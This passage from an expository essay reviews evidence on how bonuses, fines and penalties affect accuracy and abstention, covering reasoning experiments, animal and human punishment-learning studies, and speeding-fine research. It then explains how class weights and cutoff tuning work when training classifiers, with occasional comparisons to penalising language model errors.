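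| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, frequencies | 52% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, bar version | 28% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. With the large bonus, students spent 24% longer on the anchoring task but relied on the anchor about as much as with the small bonus. A one-point higher anchor raised the average estimate by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90% across the tasks.

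The data rule out all but tiny gains for the two abstract problems, but a moderate benefit remains possible for the easier versions. Disbelief in the bonus doesn't seem to explain the weak effect, because the results were very similar for the answers from students who later recalled the exact amount, about two thirds of the total.

No student used all the time available. Within each group, an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. If the extra minute caused that increase, it was worth about 65 shillings on average with the large bonus, since each question had a one in two chance of counting. At that rate, an hour would earn about a third of a month's income. Enke and colleagues suggest that the students may have found thinking too much effort, been overconfident or believed that more thought wouldn't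 help. The students reported high confidence in their answers, and the larger bonus barely changed it.

Sixty-eight researchers and Harvard students forecast the results after seeing how people performed without a bonus. On average they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. The students tested did about as well without a bonus as with the small one, but everyone answered the unpaid questions first, which could have affected the comparison.

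Students in the study could only earn a bonus or miss out on one, so the results don't show how they would have responded to a fine for each wrong answer. A fine might also have led them to decline questions, if the rules had allowed it.

### Tasks on which money helps

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. When pay did improve performance, it was usually on tasks where attention or persistence helps, such as memorising, coding words or keeping track of past outcomes to predict the next one.

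In one study, people tried to remember 28 accounting controls. Performance pay of ten cents per item, plus a bonus for the top scorers, led people to work about three minutes longer and raised recall from 9.8 items to 12.0. When people only had to recognise the items on a list, pay raised the score only from 15.8 to 16.3. Extra effort helps people search their memory, but it adds little when they only have to recognise something they have already seen.

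In another study, people heard pairs of numbers and nouns and then tried to recall the nouns. They remembered 55% of the nouns worth five cents and 18% of those worth one cent. Their pupils also widened slightly more for the five-cent nouns, a physical sign of effort. But this doesn't show that pay raised the total number of nouns remembered, because people may have neglected the one-cent nouns to concentrate on the five-cent ones. Penalizing one kind of error could shift attention in the same way.

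Higher pay didn't improve accuracy when people were already close to perfect or didn't know how to improve. In one task, people listened to four digits and repeated them with 0 or 1 added to each. Their pupils widened more when the pay was higher, but they were already 88% correct at low pay and didn't improve. In a bidding problem that is hard to solve, real money made bids more varied but didn't improve the average bid.

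Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small amount of performance pay was more likely to have an effect than raising it from a small amount to a large one. They also cite a review by Jenkins and colleagues (1998), which combined 47 studies of pay. Most of the 41 studies that measured the amount of work found a significant increase, but the effects were weak in the six that measured its quality. Pay seems to increase how much people do more than it reduces their mistakes.

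Higher pay often reduced the spread of results even when the average didn't change. In one study of how people value goods, it halved the standard deviation. If large errors do disproportionate harm, a narrower spread could be valuable even without a better average.

For their informal review, Camerer and Hogarth included studies they already knew and articles from four economics journals, and counted results instead of combining them statistically. Some of the studies with no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Camerer and Hogarth also report that pay reduced anchoring in some earlier studies, but Enke and colleagues later found no reduction at much higher stakes.

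### Moving the cutoff

Higher stakes can also shift the criterion, whether or not discrimination improves.

An animal watching for predators has to set such a cutoff. In the model that Chittka and colleagues describe, the animal accumulates evidence of danger and flees when the evidence reaches the cutoff. Raising the cutoff makes the animal flee from nothing less often, but it also decides more slowly and is more likely to miss a real predator.

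Bumblebees that face camouflaged robotic spiders seem to change both their effort and their cutoff for rejecting a flower. They inspect flowers for nearly twice as long as they need to detect a conspicuous spider, and they become accurate at finding the hidden ones. They also reject more safe flowers than bees that have met only conspicuous spiders. The longer inspection gives them better evidence, while the rejection of safe flowers is consistent with a more cautious cutoff. Both behaviors reduce the time they have to feed.

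People can become more accurate without getting better evidence. In an experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, people repeatedly bet on whether a red or a green light would come on. If red comes on at random 60% of the time, someone who always bets on red is right 60% of the time, while someone who bets on red in 60% of trials is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). People typically bet on red between 60% and 100% of the time. Higher pay moved them closer to always betting on red, which is the best policy because the individual flashes are random. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets to relieve boredom and accept more boredom when the pay is higher.

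Stakes can also affect people's willingness to take risks. In the gambling studies that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, people who played for real money were usually more cautious than people making hypothetical choices, although three studies found no difference. People who grow more cautious as the stakes rise might abstain more often, even if the ratio of gains to losses, and so the threshold t, stays the same. Their wrong-answer rate would then fall because they dislike risk, even though they know no more than before.

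### When higher stakes make people worse

Extra effort can reduce accuracy when a simple method already works well. In one study from Camerer and Hogarth's review, people used grades to predict which students had won honours. The experimenters gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Participants who earned ten cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon the formula for their own judgement and did slightly worse, getting 63% right.

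Penalties for errors can also make people less accurate. Hogarth and colleagues (1991) heavily penalised people for inaccurate forecasts while they were learning how two variables predicted an outcome. People responded by experimenting more, which lowered their overall performance. This is one of the few results in the review that clearly come from imposed losses.

Payment also slowed people on insight problems, such as measuring a set amount of water with jugs of different sizes when the familiar method doesn't work. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that working harder on the wrong approach can keep people from noticing the right one.

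Choking under pressure is a different problem, in which high stakes disrupt a skill that a person normally performs well. For example, Camerer and Hogarth note that professional basketball players make significantly fewer of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. They link choking to self-consciousness about an action that should be automatic. Playoffs differ from regular games in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns stakes at random.

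In 2009, Ariely and colleagues studied whether large incentives make people choke, or perform worse under pressure, in tests of creativity, motor skill and memory, such as throwing darts and memorising sequences. Enke and colleagues note that their own study instead tested established reasoning biases. It found no clear sign of choking. Scores on the two abstract problems were slightly lower with the large bonus, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

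Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the harmful effects in their review to be controversial because of problems with the methods, and they urged other researchers to try to replicate them. The safer conclusion is that more effort can worsen performance on some tasks, so stronger incentives can't be assumed to be harmless.

### When effort becomes accuracy

Effort improves accuracy when the decision-maker already has a method that works or can gather better evidence by taking longer. A bee comparing similar colours can look for longer, and someone trying to recall a list can keep searching their memory. But someone who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result may think for longer and still get the wrong answer.

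Camerer and Hogarth compare effort to labour, and the knowledge and skills that people bring to a task to capital. Someone looking for the cheapest route through a network of roads can add up the cost of every route, which takes a lot of effort. If they know how to work backwards from the destination, they can find the same answer with much less. Within an hour, payment can get people to put in more effort, but it rarely gives them a method they don't already know.

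The data from Nairobi fit this account. The Cognitive Reflection Test was the only task with a significant gain, and its tempting answers are easy to check. A ball that costs 10 shillings and a bat that costs 100 more add up to 120 shillings, which is more than the stated total. A student who pauses to do the sum can find the mistake without knowing any new theory. The card problem has no such simple check, and a hundredfold increase in the bonus didn't help on either version.

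Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Across all payment levels, 14% of answers to the abstract card problem were correct, compared with 57% for the version about drinking in a bar. The two versions have the same logic, but the bar version lets people use what they already know about catching rule-breakers. Presenting base rates as frequencies with a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 26%.

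Experience can also improve performance more than money does. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate by Smith and Walker (1993) that, in one kind of auction, a single session of practice brought bids closer to the theoretical prediction by about as much as a tenfold increase in pay. They also think incentives matter for acquiring skills over the long term, which experiments lasting one to three hours can't measure. The students in Nairobi had little chance to learn a new method, whereas the bees learned about the colours during the experiment. The bee studies are therefore the closer comparison for penalising a model's errors during training, and the student bonuses are closer to telling a model about a penalty, though a bee's learning differs greatly from an update to a model's weights.

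What people learn from costly errors can also fail to carry over to new conditions. In another kind of auction that Camerer and Hogarth discuss, an item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows its exact value. The winner is often the person who overestimated it most, and so tends to pay too much. People who repeatedly bid against two others learned to bid less and mostly avoided this mistake. The experimenters then increased the number of bidders from three to six, which makes it more likely that somebody's estimate is far too high. The participants should have lowered their bids further, but they raised them.

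## Experiments on people and animals: how often a penalty comes and how large it is

In decision theory, the expected loss from a penalty is its size multiplied by its probability. Losing 10 points four times in ten is as bad as losing 40 points one time in ten, since both give an average loss of 4 points per attempt. Someone who knows these figures can act on the average immediately, but a bee in a maze has to estimate it from the penalties it has received, and a few attempts give a poor estimate when penalties are rare.

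### Why rare penalties teach less

Suppose a shortcut saves 3 points each time but carries one of these two penalties. Either way it loses 1 point on average, so the best policy is to avoid it. Now suppose many people each try the shortcut several times and judge it by their own average result. The table shows the share of people who would still see an average gain.

| Tries | Lose 10 points, 40% of the time | Lose 40 points, 10% of the time |
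|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 59% |
| 20 | 13% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% |

After five tries, 59% of the people who face the rare penalty have never received it, so the shortcut looks penalty-free. The other 41% have received it at least once and think the shortcut loses them 8 points or more per try, at least twice the true figure. The average belief across the group is correct, but most people are too optimistic, even though nobody in this example reasons badly.

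Making the rare penalty larger doesn't affect people who haven't yet received it. If it rose from 40 points to 400, the shortcut would still look profitable to the same 59% of people after five tries. Doubling the penalty's frequency to 20% would cut that share to 33%. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a penalty can only affect errors that appear among the sampled outputs.

Psychologists call this pattern the underweighting of rare events. It appears in decisions from experience, where people learn the odds from outcomes instead of reading them. More tries help only if the learner uses all of them. Someone who relies on the last five outcomes stays in the top row of the table no matter how many tries they make.

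Four experiments with a total of 816 students and online workers compared frequent inspections and small fines with rare inspections and large fines. Participants repeatedly had the chance to gain by breaking a rule, and the expected fine was the same under both policies. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more, even when the experimenters announced the size of the fine in advance. The difference was greatest among people who had broken the rule most often when there was no enforcement. It also grew as inspections became rarer and disappeared when they were moderately common, as expected if people neglect rare events.

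In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues studied the same question with a computer game. Players clicked on two planets to trade with them, and each click had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. Later, clicks on one planet sometimes also attracted a pirate ship, which took a share of the player's points six seconds after it appeared. Clicks on the other planet attracted only harmless ships, so the best policy was to trade only with that planet.

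In one experiment, clicking on the bad planet attracted pirates 10%, 20% or 40% of the time, depending on the player's group. Players in the 40% group avoided the planet most, but their expected loss per click was also the highest. The next experiment, with 94 people, made the expected loss equal. In one group, each click on the bad planet had a 40% chance of attracting pirates who took 10% of the player's points. In the other, it had a 10% chance of attracting pirates who took 40%. The group with more frequent, smaller losses still avoided the bad planet more.

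In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison with 267 people from 24 countries and also found more avoidance when losses were mild and frequent. In both experiments, players had only nine minutes with the pirates before being told where the pirates came from, so the results concern early learning.

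### Speeding tickets

Studies of speeding fines test whether the size of a penalty matters outside the laboratory. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses data from speed cameras in Ricany, a town just outside Prague. The cameras recorded 26 million trips by 1.3 million cars, whether or not the cars were speeding. The police sent a ticket of about $40 for cars measured at least 14 km/h above the limit, a cutoff they never made public. At 23 km/h above the limit, the fine rose to about $85.

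Dušek and Traxler compared cars just below each cutoff with cars just above it. Drivers whose speeds differ by a fraction of a kilometre per hour should be alike in other ways, so a difference in their later driving probably comes from the ticket. A ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit from 30% to 20%. The share fast enough for another ticket fell by about 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%. Speeding also fell in the other camera zones, and drivers didn't seem to make up for it by going faster between zones.

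The tickets did not make future speeding more expensive, because fines were the same for repeat offenders and insurers didn't learn about the tickets. A driver who already knew the chance and size of a fine would therefore have had no reason to slow down, which suggests that the ticket taught drivers something about enforcement.

More than doubling the fine had no statistically significant extra effect on average, though it did when driving conditions favoured speeding. Dušek and Traxler think that drivers learn coarsely, so even a small fine convinces them that any speeding is risky, and a larger one adds little. But the comparison of fines used only about 16,000 cars, while the comparison between a ticket and no ticket used about 225,000. All the estimates for the higher fine showed a further reduction, and some were fairly large, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

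How quickly a penalty arrives also seems to matter little. In a separate study, Dušek and Traxler found that tickets reduced speeding immediately and lastingly, with no robust difference between quick and delayed tickets. Similarly, players in the pirate game learned about equally well whether the ship appeared at once or up to three seconds after their click.

Larger fines made a measurable difference in Florida. In *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?*, Goncalves and Mello (2022) analysed 1.7 million speeding tickets from 1,960 highway patrol officers. Officers can reduce a fine by writing down a lower speed than they observed, and nearly a third of tickets list a speed exactly nine miles per hour above the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by $75. Some officers do this far more often than others, so a driver's fine depends partly on who makes the stop.

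Goncalves and Mello used these differences between officers to estimate the effect of a larger fine. Adding $125 to a fine reduced a driver's chance of another recorded traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points. The effect is proportionally small, since a 10% larger fine would reduce repeat offending by only about 0.7%.

Drivers' responses varied widely around the average. Those whom almost every officer would fine harshly didn't improve after a harsh fine, and may even have offended more. Drivers who usually received leniency responded about three times as strongly as the average. Fines had the least deterrent effect on the drivers most likely to offend again. According to Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, officers' discretion reduces safety, and about half of that loss comes from giving harsh fines to the least responsive drivers.

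Finland's fines vary much more in size. A driver who exceeds the limit by up to 20 km/h pays a fixed fine of at most €200. Beyond that, the fine depends on income and has no upper limit. In 2019, the police fined one ice hockey player about €120,000. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no sign that drivers with high incomes stayed just below the cutoff, even though they have a strong reason to. Kaila contrasts this with earlier research by Traxler and colleagues in Germany, where fines are the same for everyone and drivers do cluster just below the speeds at which the fine increases.

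Finnish drivers did respond to a large fine after they had received one. Drivers just above the cutoff paid about €200 more on average than those just below it, and their reoffending over the next six months was 15% lower. Among the quarter of drivers with the lowest incomes, the fine rose by about €50 at the cutoff and reoffending hardly changed. Among the quarter with the highest incomes, the fine rose by about €500 and reoffending fell by 4.5 percentage points. Kaila found that the income groups responded similarly to small increases in fixed fines, so the size of the fine seems to explain the difference better than income does.

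The Finnish results are good evidence that the size of a fine can matter. A large fine changed behaviour when drivers received it, although the threat of the same fine had no visible effect. The increase in the Czech fine, about $45, may have been too small for the study to detect an effect. None of these studies varied how often speeding leads to a ticket, so they only indirectly support the claim that frequency matters more than size. The laboratory experiments test that claim directly, but with much smaller stakes.

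### Disliking a penalty without learning from it

Even a frequent and unpleasant penalty may not change behaviour if the learner doesn't connect it with the action that caused it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained 48 rats to press two levers for food, then linked one lever to a warning signal and an electric shock (*Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*).

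Fifteen rats sharply reduced their presses on the punished lever and kept using the safe one. The other 33 cut back modestly on both levers. The warning signal interrupted their pressing about as much as it did for the rats that learned, so they did fear the shock. They still didn't single out the lever that caused it, even though the experimenters had increased the shock more for them during training. Their response resembles over-refusal, since they gave up some harmless presses and kept making many harmful ones.

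People divide in a similar way. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues gave 135 people an earlier version of the pirate game. Only 43 learned to avoid the bad planet. The other 92 clicked as much overall and disliked losing points as strongly. They also knew which ship took their points, but they hadn't worked out that their clicks on one planet were attracting it.

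This misunderstanding also affected how they used shields, which players could sometimes buy for 50 points to block an attack. Both groups bought shields about equally often, but the people who hadn't made the connection didn't use them significantly more against pirates than against harmless ships. They also did not gain significantly over the penalty phase, while the people who avoided the bad planet kept gaining points.

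In the 2023 and 2025 versions of the game, the experimenters eventually told players which planet attracted the pirates. Players had to pass a short test on this before a final three-minute round. The table shows when they began to avoid the bad planet.

| Experiments | Before the explanation | Only after the explanation | Little avoidance even then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, three experiments, 404 people | 26% | 47% | 27% |
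| Zeng and colleagues, 267 people | 26% | 47% | 27% |

Almost half of the players changed their behavior after getting a page of information, though they had not done so after nine minutes of losses. They already wanted to keep their points but didn't know how. A larger penalty would have given them a stronger reason to change, but they still would not have known what to change.

The players who barely responded to the explanation are harder to understand. They passed the test but afterwards still tended to blame the safe planet for some of the attacks. Zeng and colleagues found little evidence that these players were acting out of habit. The players could describe their own choices accurately and believed those choices were the best way to earn points.

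Rare penalties made this outcome more likely. One possible reason is that the players' own experience gave them little evidence for the explanation. If each click on the bad planet has a 10% chance of attracting pirates, a player who clicks on it ten times still has a 35% chance of seeing none.

When 128 of the people in Zeng and colleagues' experiment played again six months later, most showed the same pattern as before, so chance alone doesn't explain the differences between players. The final round was short, however, and some players might have changed their behaviour with more time. The rewards were also modest, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth of players, so the share of players showing each pattern could be different if more money were at stake.

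A trained penalty, like the pirates' attacks, works only if the learner connects it to the action that caused it, but with a stated penalty the learner can be told in advance which error is penalized. The players' results don't show which kind would work better for a language model.

### Abstaining too little and avoiding too long

People who can abstain don't always do so at the right times. Moustafa, Sheynin and Myers (2015), in *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior*, asked 200 students to sort four images into two categories over 160 trials. The students could skip any trial without gaining or losing points.

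For two of the images, a correct answer earned 25 points and a wrong answer lost nothing, so students should always have answered. For the other two, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 25 points. Each image belonged to its usual category only 80% of the time, so even the best answer to these two images lost 5 points on average, while skipping lost nothing. In terms of the threshold t, students should have answered at any confidence for the first pair but only with complete certainty for the second.

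When students skipped, they mostly skipped the images on which they could only lose points. But 38% of students in the basic version never skipped, even though the instructions explained the option.

Moustafa and colleagues suspected that these students disliked not knowing what would have happened if they had answered. So in another version of the task, the computer showed after each skip which answer would have won or lost points. Contrary to what the researchers expected, students skipped the images that carried a penalty less often and finished with fewer points. The share who never skipped was 50.5%, compared with 38% before, but this difference could be due to chance.

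Moustafa and colleagues looked for another explanation by fitting a learning model to each student's choices. The results suggested that students who never skipped valued getting no response to an answer almost like a reward, and that they adjusted more slowly after bad outcomes. With the penalised images, no response meant that the answer was correct, so some students may have found being right worthwhile even though it earned no points. If so, the points didn't fully describe what they were trying to achieve, and maximising points wasn't necessarily the best policy for them.

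Penalties can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a learner continues to avoid something worthwhile. Suppose a different shortcut saves 3 points and has a 20% chance of losing 10. It gains 1 point on average, so it is worth taking. A learner who gives it up as soon as its average result becomes negative will do so if the penalty comes on any of the first three tries, which has a 49% chance of happening.

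A learner who gives up a shortcut gets no more results from it and can't discover that it was a good choice. Someone who thinks too highly of a shortcut keeps taking it, and later penalties can correct the mistake. Experience therefore corrects too little avoidance more easily than too much. Researchers often call this the hot stove effect, after the idea that a cat burned by sitting on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

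The drivers near Prague seem to have slowed down more than was necessary to avoid fines. The police ignored speeds less than 14 km/h above the limit, but after a ticket most drivers also made far fewer trips at 7 to 14 km/h above it. They drove many of those trips just below the limit instead. Because they slowed down so much, they could not find out at what speed enforcement began. Dušek and Traxler found that drivers had not drifted back towards their old speeds even after two years.

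Repeat offenders were an exception, slowing down only a little after their first ticket and further after their second. The wider avoidance benefited the town because the speeds that drivers gave up were illegal and less safe. The same behaviour would be a drawback if it led people to give up harmless actions.

Avoidance can also fade. In Finland, the effect of a larger fine was no longer statistically significant 12 months after the offence. Kaila suggests that drivers assume fines rise steadily with speed, so an unexpectedly large fine makes them think the whole schedule is steeper. In Kaila's model, some drivers' beliefs then rise and fall in cycles and never settle on the true schedule. The Czech and Finnish findings are compatible, because the Czech finding concerns the effect of receiving any ticket and the Finnish finding concerns the extra effect of a larger fine.

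One way to supply the missing information is to show learners what an avoided option would have brought. In the experiment by Moustafa and colleagues, this made students less likely to skip, which lowered their scores because skipping was the right choice. But it could help a learner who has begun to avoid something worthwhile. The company with the reference service could similarly record the answer the model would have given whenever it says "I don't know", and check how many of those answers were correct.

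## Weighting costly mistakes more heavily when training classifiers

Many of the rats and people in the punishment experiments never worked out which action brought the penalty. A developer who trains a classifier can avoid this problem, because the training program ties each penalty to a particular example. The developer picks a costly class, such as scans that show a tumour, and multiplies the loss on every example of it by a class weight, w:

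training loss = w × (loss on tumour scans) + (loss on healthy scans).

Setting the training weight to w = 10 makes a missed tumour count ten times as much as a false alarm. Researchers call this a weighted loss, or importance weighting. Many use it because one class is rare, not because mistakes on that class are more serious, but the calculation is the same. A class weight may leave the finished classifier almost unchanged. When it does change the classifier, it usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

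### A tumour detector whose misses count ten times

Suppose the detector cannot distinguish between 100 scans, 20 of which show tumours, so it gives them all the same probability of a tumour, p. Without a class weight, the loss is −20 ln p − 80 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 20%. If the detector flags only scans with a probability above 50%, it flags none of these and misses all 20 tumours.

With w = 10, the loss becomes −200 ln p − 80 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 200/280, or 71%. The detector now flags all 100 scans, so it finds all 20 tumours and raises 80 false alarms. Errors rise from 20 to 80, but their total cost falls from 200 to 80.

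In general, if a share q of similar scans show tumours, the weighted detector outputs wq/(wq + 1 − q). This exceeds 50% when q exceeds 1/(1 + w), or about 9% here, which is also the best cutoff at these error costs. The developer could therefore have trained the detector without weights and flagged every scan it scored above 9%. Its outputs could then also have been read as probabilities, whereas the weighted detector outputs 71% for scans of which only 20% show tumours.

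The class weight matters in this example because the detector can't tell the scans apart and must misclassify some. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) compares this to fitting a straight line to points on a curve, where the line must miss some points and the weights influence which ones.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, compares two models on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. A model limited to a straight boundary made more mistakes on whichever crescent had the lower weight, while a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, separated the crescents completely at every weighting.

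### Why class weights can lose their effect

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, so training doesn't require misclassifying some examples to get others right. The simplest case is a set of examples that a straight boundary can separate.

Suppose the most suspicious healthy scan has an evidence score of 0 and the least suspicious tumour scan has a score of 2. Any boundary b between them gives no training errors. Let R be the steepness with which the detector's confidence rises on either side of the boundary. The usual logarithmic loss shrinks almost exponentially once the detector is confident and right, so the loss on these two scans is roughly

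e^(−Rb) + w·e^(−R(2 − b)).

Training then goes through these steps:

1. Once every example is on the correct side, the program can still lower the loss by increasing R. This makes the detector more confident without changing any verdict, so R keeps growing for as long as training continues.
2. As R grows, the loss on distant examples shrinks much faster than the loss on those nearest the boundary. The nearest examples soon account for almost all of the loss.
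3. At any given R, the boundary with the lowest loss is b = 1 − (ln w)/(2R). With w = 10, ln w stays at 2.3 while R grows.
4. The boundary is therefore at 0.42 when R = 2, at 0.88 when R = 10 and at 0.99 when R = 100. It approaches 1, where it would have been without a class weight.

The boundary at 1 is the maximum-margin boundary, the one with the largest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Keeping the boundary at 0.42 when R = 100 would take a class weight of 10^50.

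*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving the tumour scans a weight of 10 is the same as including ten copies of each. The copies have the same scores as the originals, so the gap and the maximum-margin boundary don't change.

### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same thing happens in practical networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, using 17 class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training photographs, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones on this measure.

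The networks also largely agreed about individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but started from different random values. (The first figure uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some of the random variation, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

These networks still got 15 to 20% of the test photographs wrong. They could have made fewer mistakes on dogs by making more on cats, but even a weight of 256 didn't reliably cause this. Class weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training photographs, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

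The effect of class weights takes a long time to disappear. Developers typically train the language model BERT for three or four epochs on a new task, but in a test on recognising paraphrases, the more heavily weighted versions took over 100 epochs to settle. Many classifiers in use may therefore have stopped training before the effect disappeared.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) attribute the early effect to a difference in learning speed. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two kinds and 10 each of the others. Without class weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training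 ends at the same solution with or without the weights.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large values of a network's internal weights, restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. In the two-scan example, it would stop R from growing, and if R stopped at 10, the detector's boundary would stay at 0.88. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit R in this way and didn't restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result awkward because it makes the influence of a class weight depend on an apparently unrelated setting.

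Vo's repetition of the experiment gave mixed results on this point. By about epoch 230, all the networks trained with class weights from 1:128 to 128:1 labelled about half of the test photographs as dogs, which was the true share. L2 regularisation restored some of the class weights' effect when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one animal outnumbered the other by between 4 and 16 to 1, class weights didn't correct the imbalance, with or without L2. Vo trained only three networks per setting and suspects that the different sizes of the training sets affected the comparison.

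### A loss that keeps the weights effective

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential decay of the usual loss, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that shrinks more slowly, for example in inverse proportion to the distance from the boundary. In the two-scan example, the best boundary is then at 2/(1 + √w), which is 0.48 for w = 10 however large R becomes.

They tested this on two sets of photographs, training each network until it fitted all its training examples. In the first set, cats outnumbered dogs by 10 to 1. In the second, the task was to recognise hair colour, and some combinations of hair colour and sex were rare. The test sets were balanced. Standard class weights offset the imbalance in numbers, and stronger ones more than offset it. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

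| Loss | Class weights | Cats and dogs | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | None | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Logarithmic | Standard | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Logarithmic | Stronger | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Slower-decaying | None | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Slower-decaying | Standard | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Slower-decaying | Stronger | 63.0% | 82.7% |

Class weights clearly improved accuracy with the slower-decaying loss but not with the logarithmic loss. However, the slower-decaying loss did worse without weights, so on cats and dogs the standard weights only brought it level with unweighted training on the logarithmic loss. Stopping training early was a strong alternative to changing the loss. With early stopping and standard weights, the logarithmic loss reached 62.5% accuracy on cats and dogs and 84.9% on hair colour.

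Even when class weights work, a given weight may not have the effect the developer expects. In the theoretical setting that Wang and colleagues analyse, a class outnumbered 10 to 1 needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studies an intermediate case, in which developers retrain only a network's last layer and the model can't fit every example. Class weights still work there, but they have to be larger when the layer has many inputs relative to the number of examples.

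For instance, if the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, the usual weight is 4. With one input feature for every five examples, Stromberg and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 7 to equalise the two classes' error rates. With more than two features for every five examples, no class weight can equalise them. These figures assume idealised data and a squared-error loss, but smaller training sets also needed larger weights in tests on photographs. A developer who sets w to the true cost of an error may therefore get a classifier that behaves as if the cost were lower.

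### Changing the verdicts after training

The developer can instead train the classifier normally and then move its cutoff, from 50% to 9% in the tumour example. The developer can also adjust each class's score before the classifier picks the highest. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) describes a common version, which subtracts from each score a multiple of the logarithm of that class's share of the training data. If 10% of the training scans show tumours and the multiple is 1, the tumour score rises by 2.3 and the healthy score by 0.1. With two classes, this has the same effect as moving the cutoff, here from 50% to 10%.

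Developers can also build the score adjustment into the training loss. Mor and Carmon (2025) show in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* that its effect then fades, as a class weight's does, because the scores eventually grow so large that the adjustment barely changes them. In their analysis, the adjustment works if developers apply it after training and choose its size well. The best size can differ greatly from the usual logarithmic one.

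A cutoff based on costs also relies on accurate probabilities, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns. If the probabilities are inaccurate, the developer can instead choose the cutoff by testing several on examples the classifier hasn't trained on.

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, tested class weights and cutoff tuning on 45 classification tasks with four types of model. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the cases and most of its alarms are right. Tuning the cutoff alone raised F1 by 0.059 on average. Combining it with class weights raised F1 by 0.055, but one type of model couldn't use class weights. For the other three types, tuning the cutoff alone raised F1 by about 0.067, so adding class weights brought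 no benefit on average.

Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data, and results varied widely between tasks. Tuning the cutoff made no difference for one type of model on a well-known credit card payment dataset, although that type gained the most across the 45 tasks. F1 also combines misses and false alarms into one score, so these averages don't show which of the two fell.

Moving the cutoff has two practical advantages over using class weights. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, found that the two methods classified faults about equally well, but class weights made the model's probabilities less accurate. A developer can also change a cutoff immediately if the costs of errors change, whereas changing a class weight requires retraining the model.

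### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Medical screening studies report missed cases and false alarms separately. *Enhancing sarcopenia screening in primary care* trained a model of many small decision trees to detect sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, and varied the class weight on people with the condition. The table scales the results to 1,000 people, 182 of whom have sarcopenia, the same proportion as in the study's population.

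| Class weight | Cases missed | Healthy people flagged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 93 | 127 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 122 | 147 |
| 9 | 19 | 153 | 172 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 9 avoided 15 misses and added about 60 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as nine false alarms, the total harm fell from the equivalent of about 400 false alarms to about 325. Discrimination, the chance that the model scored a random person with sarcopenia above a random person without it, hardly changed. It was 91% at a weight of 1 and 92% at 4.5.

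*Machine learning for Alzheimer’s disease progression under extreme class imbalance* also found no benefit from a much larger weight. The same measure of discrimination was 91.2% for an unweighted model and 90.1% for one that weighted the rare cases about 185 times as heavily. The study had few cases of progression, and weighting them more heavily didn't give the model more examples to learn from.

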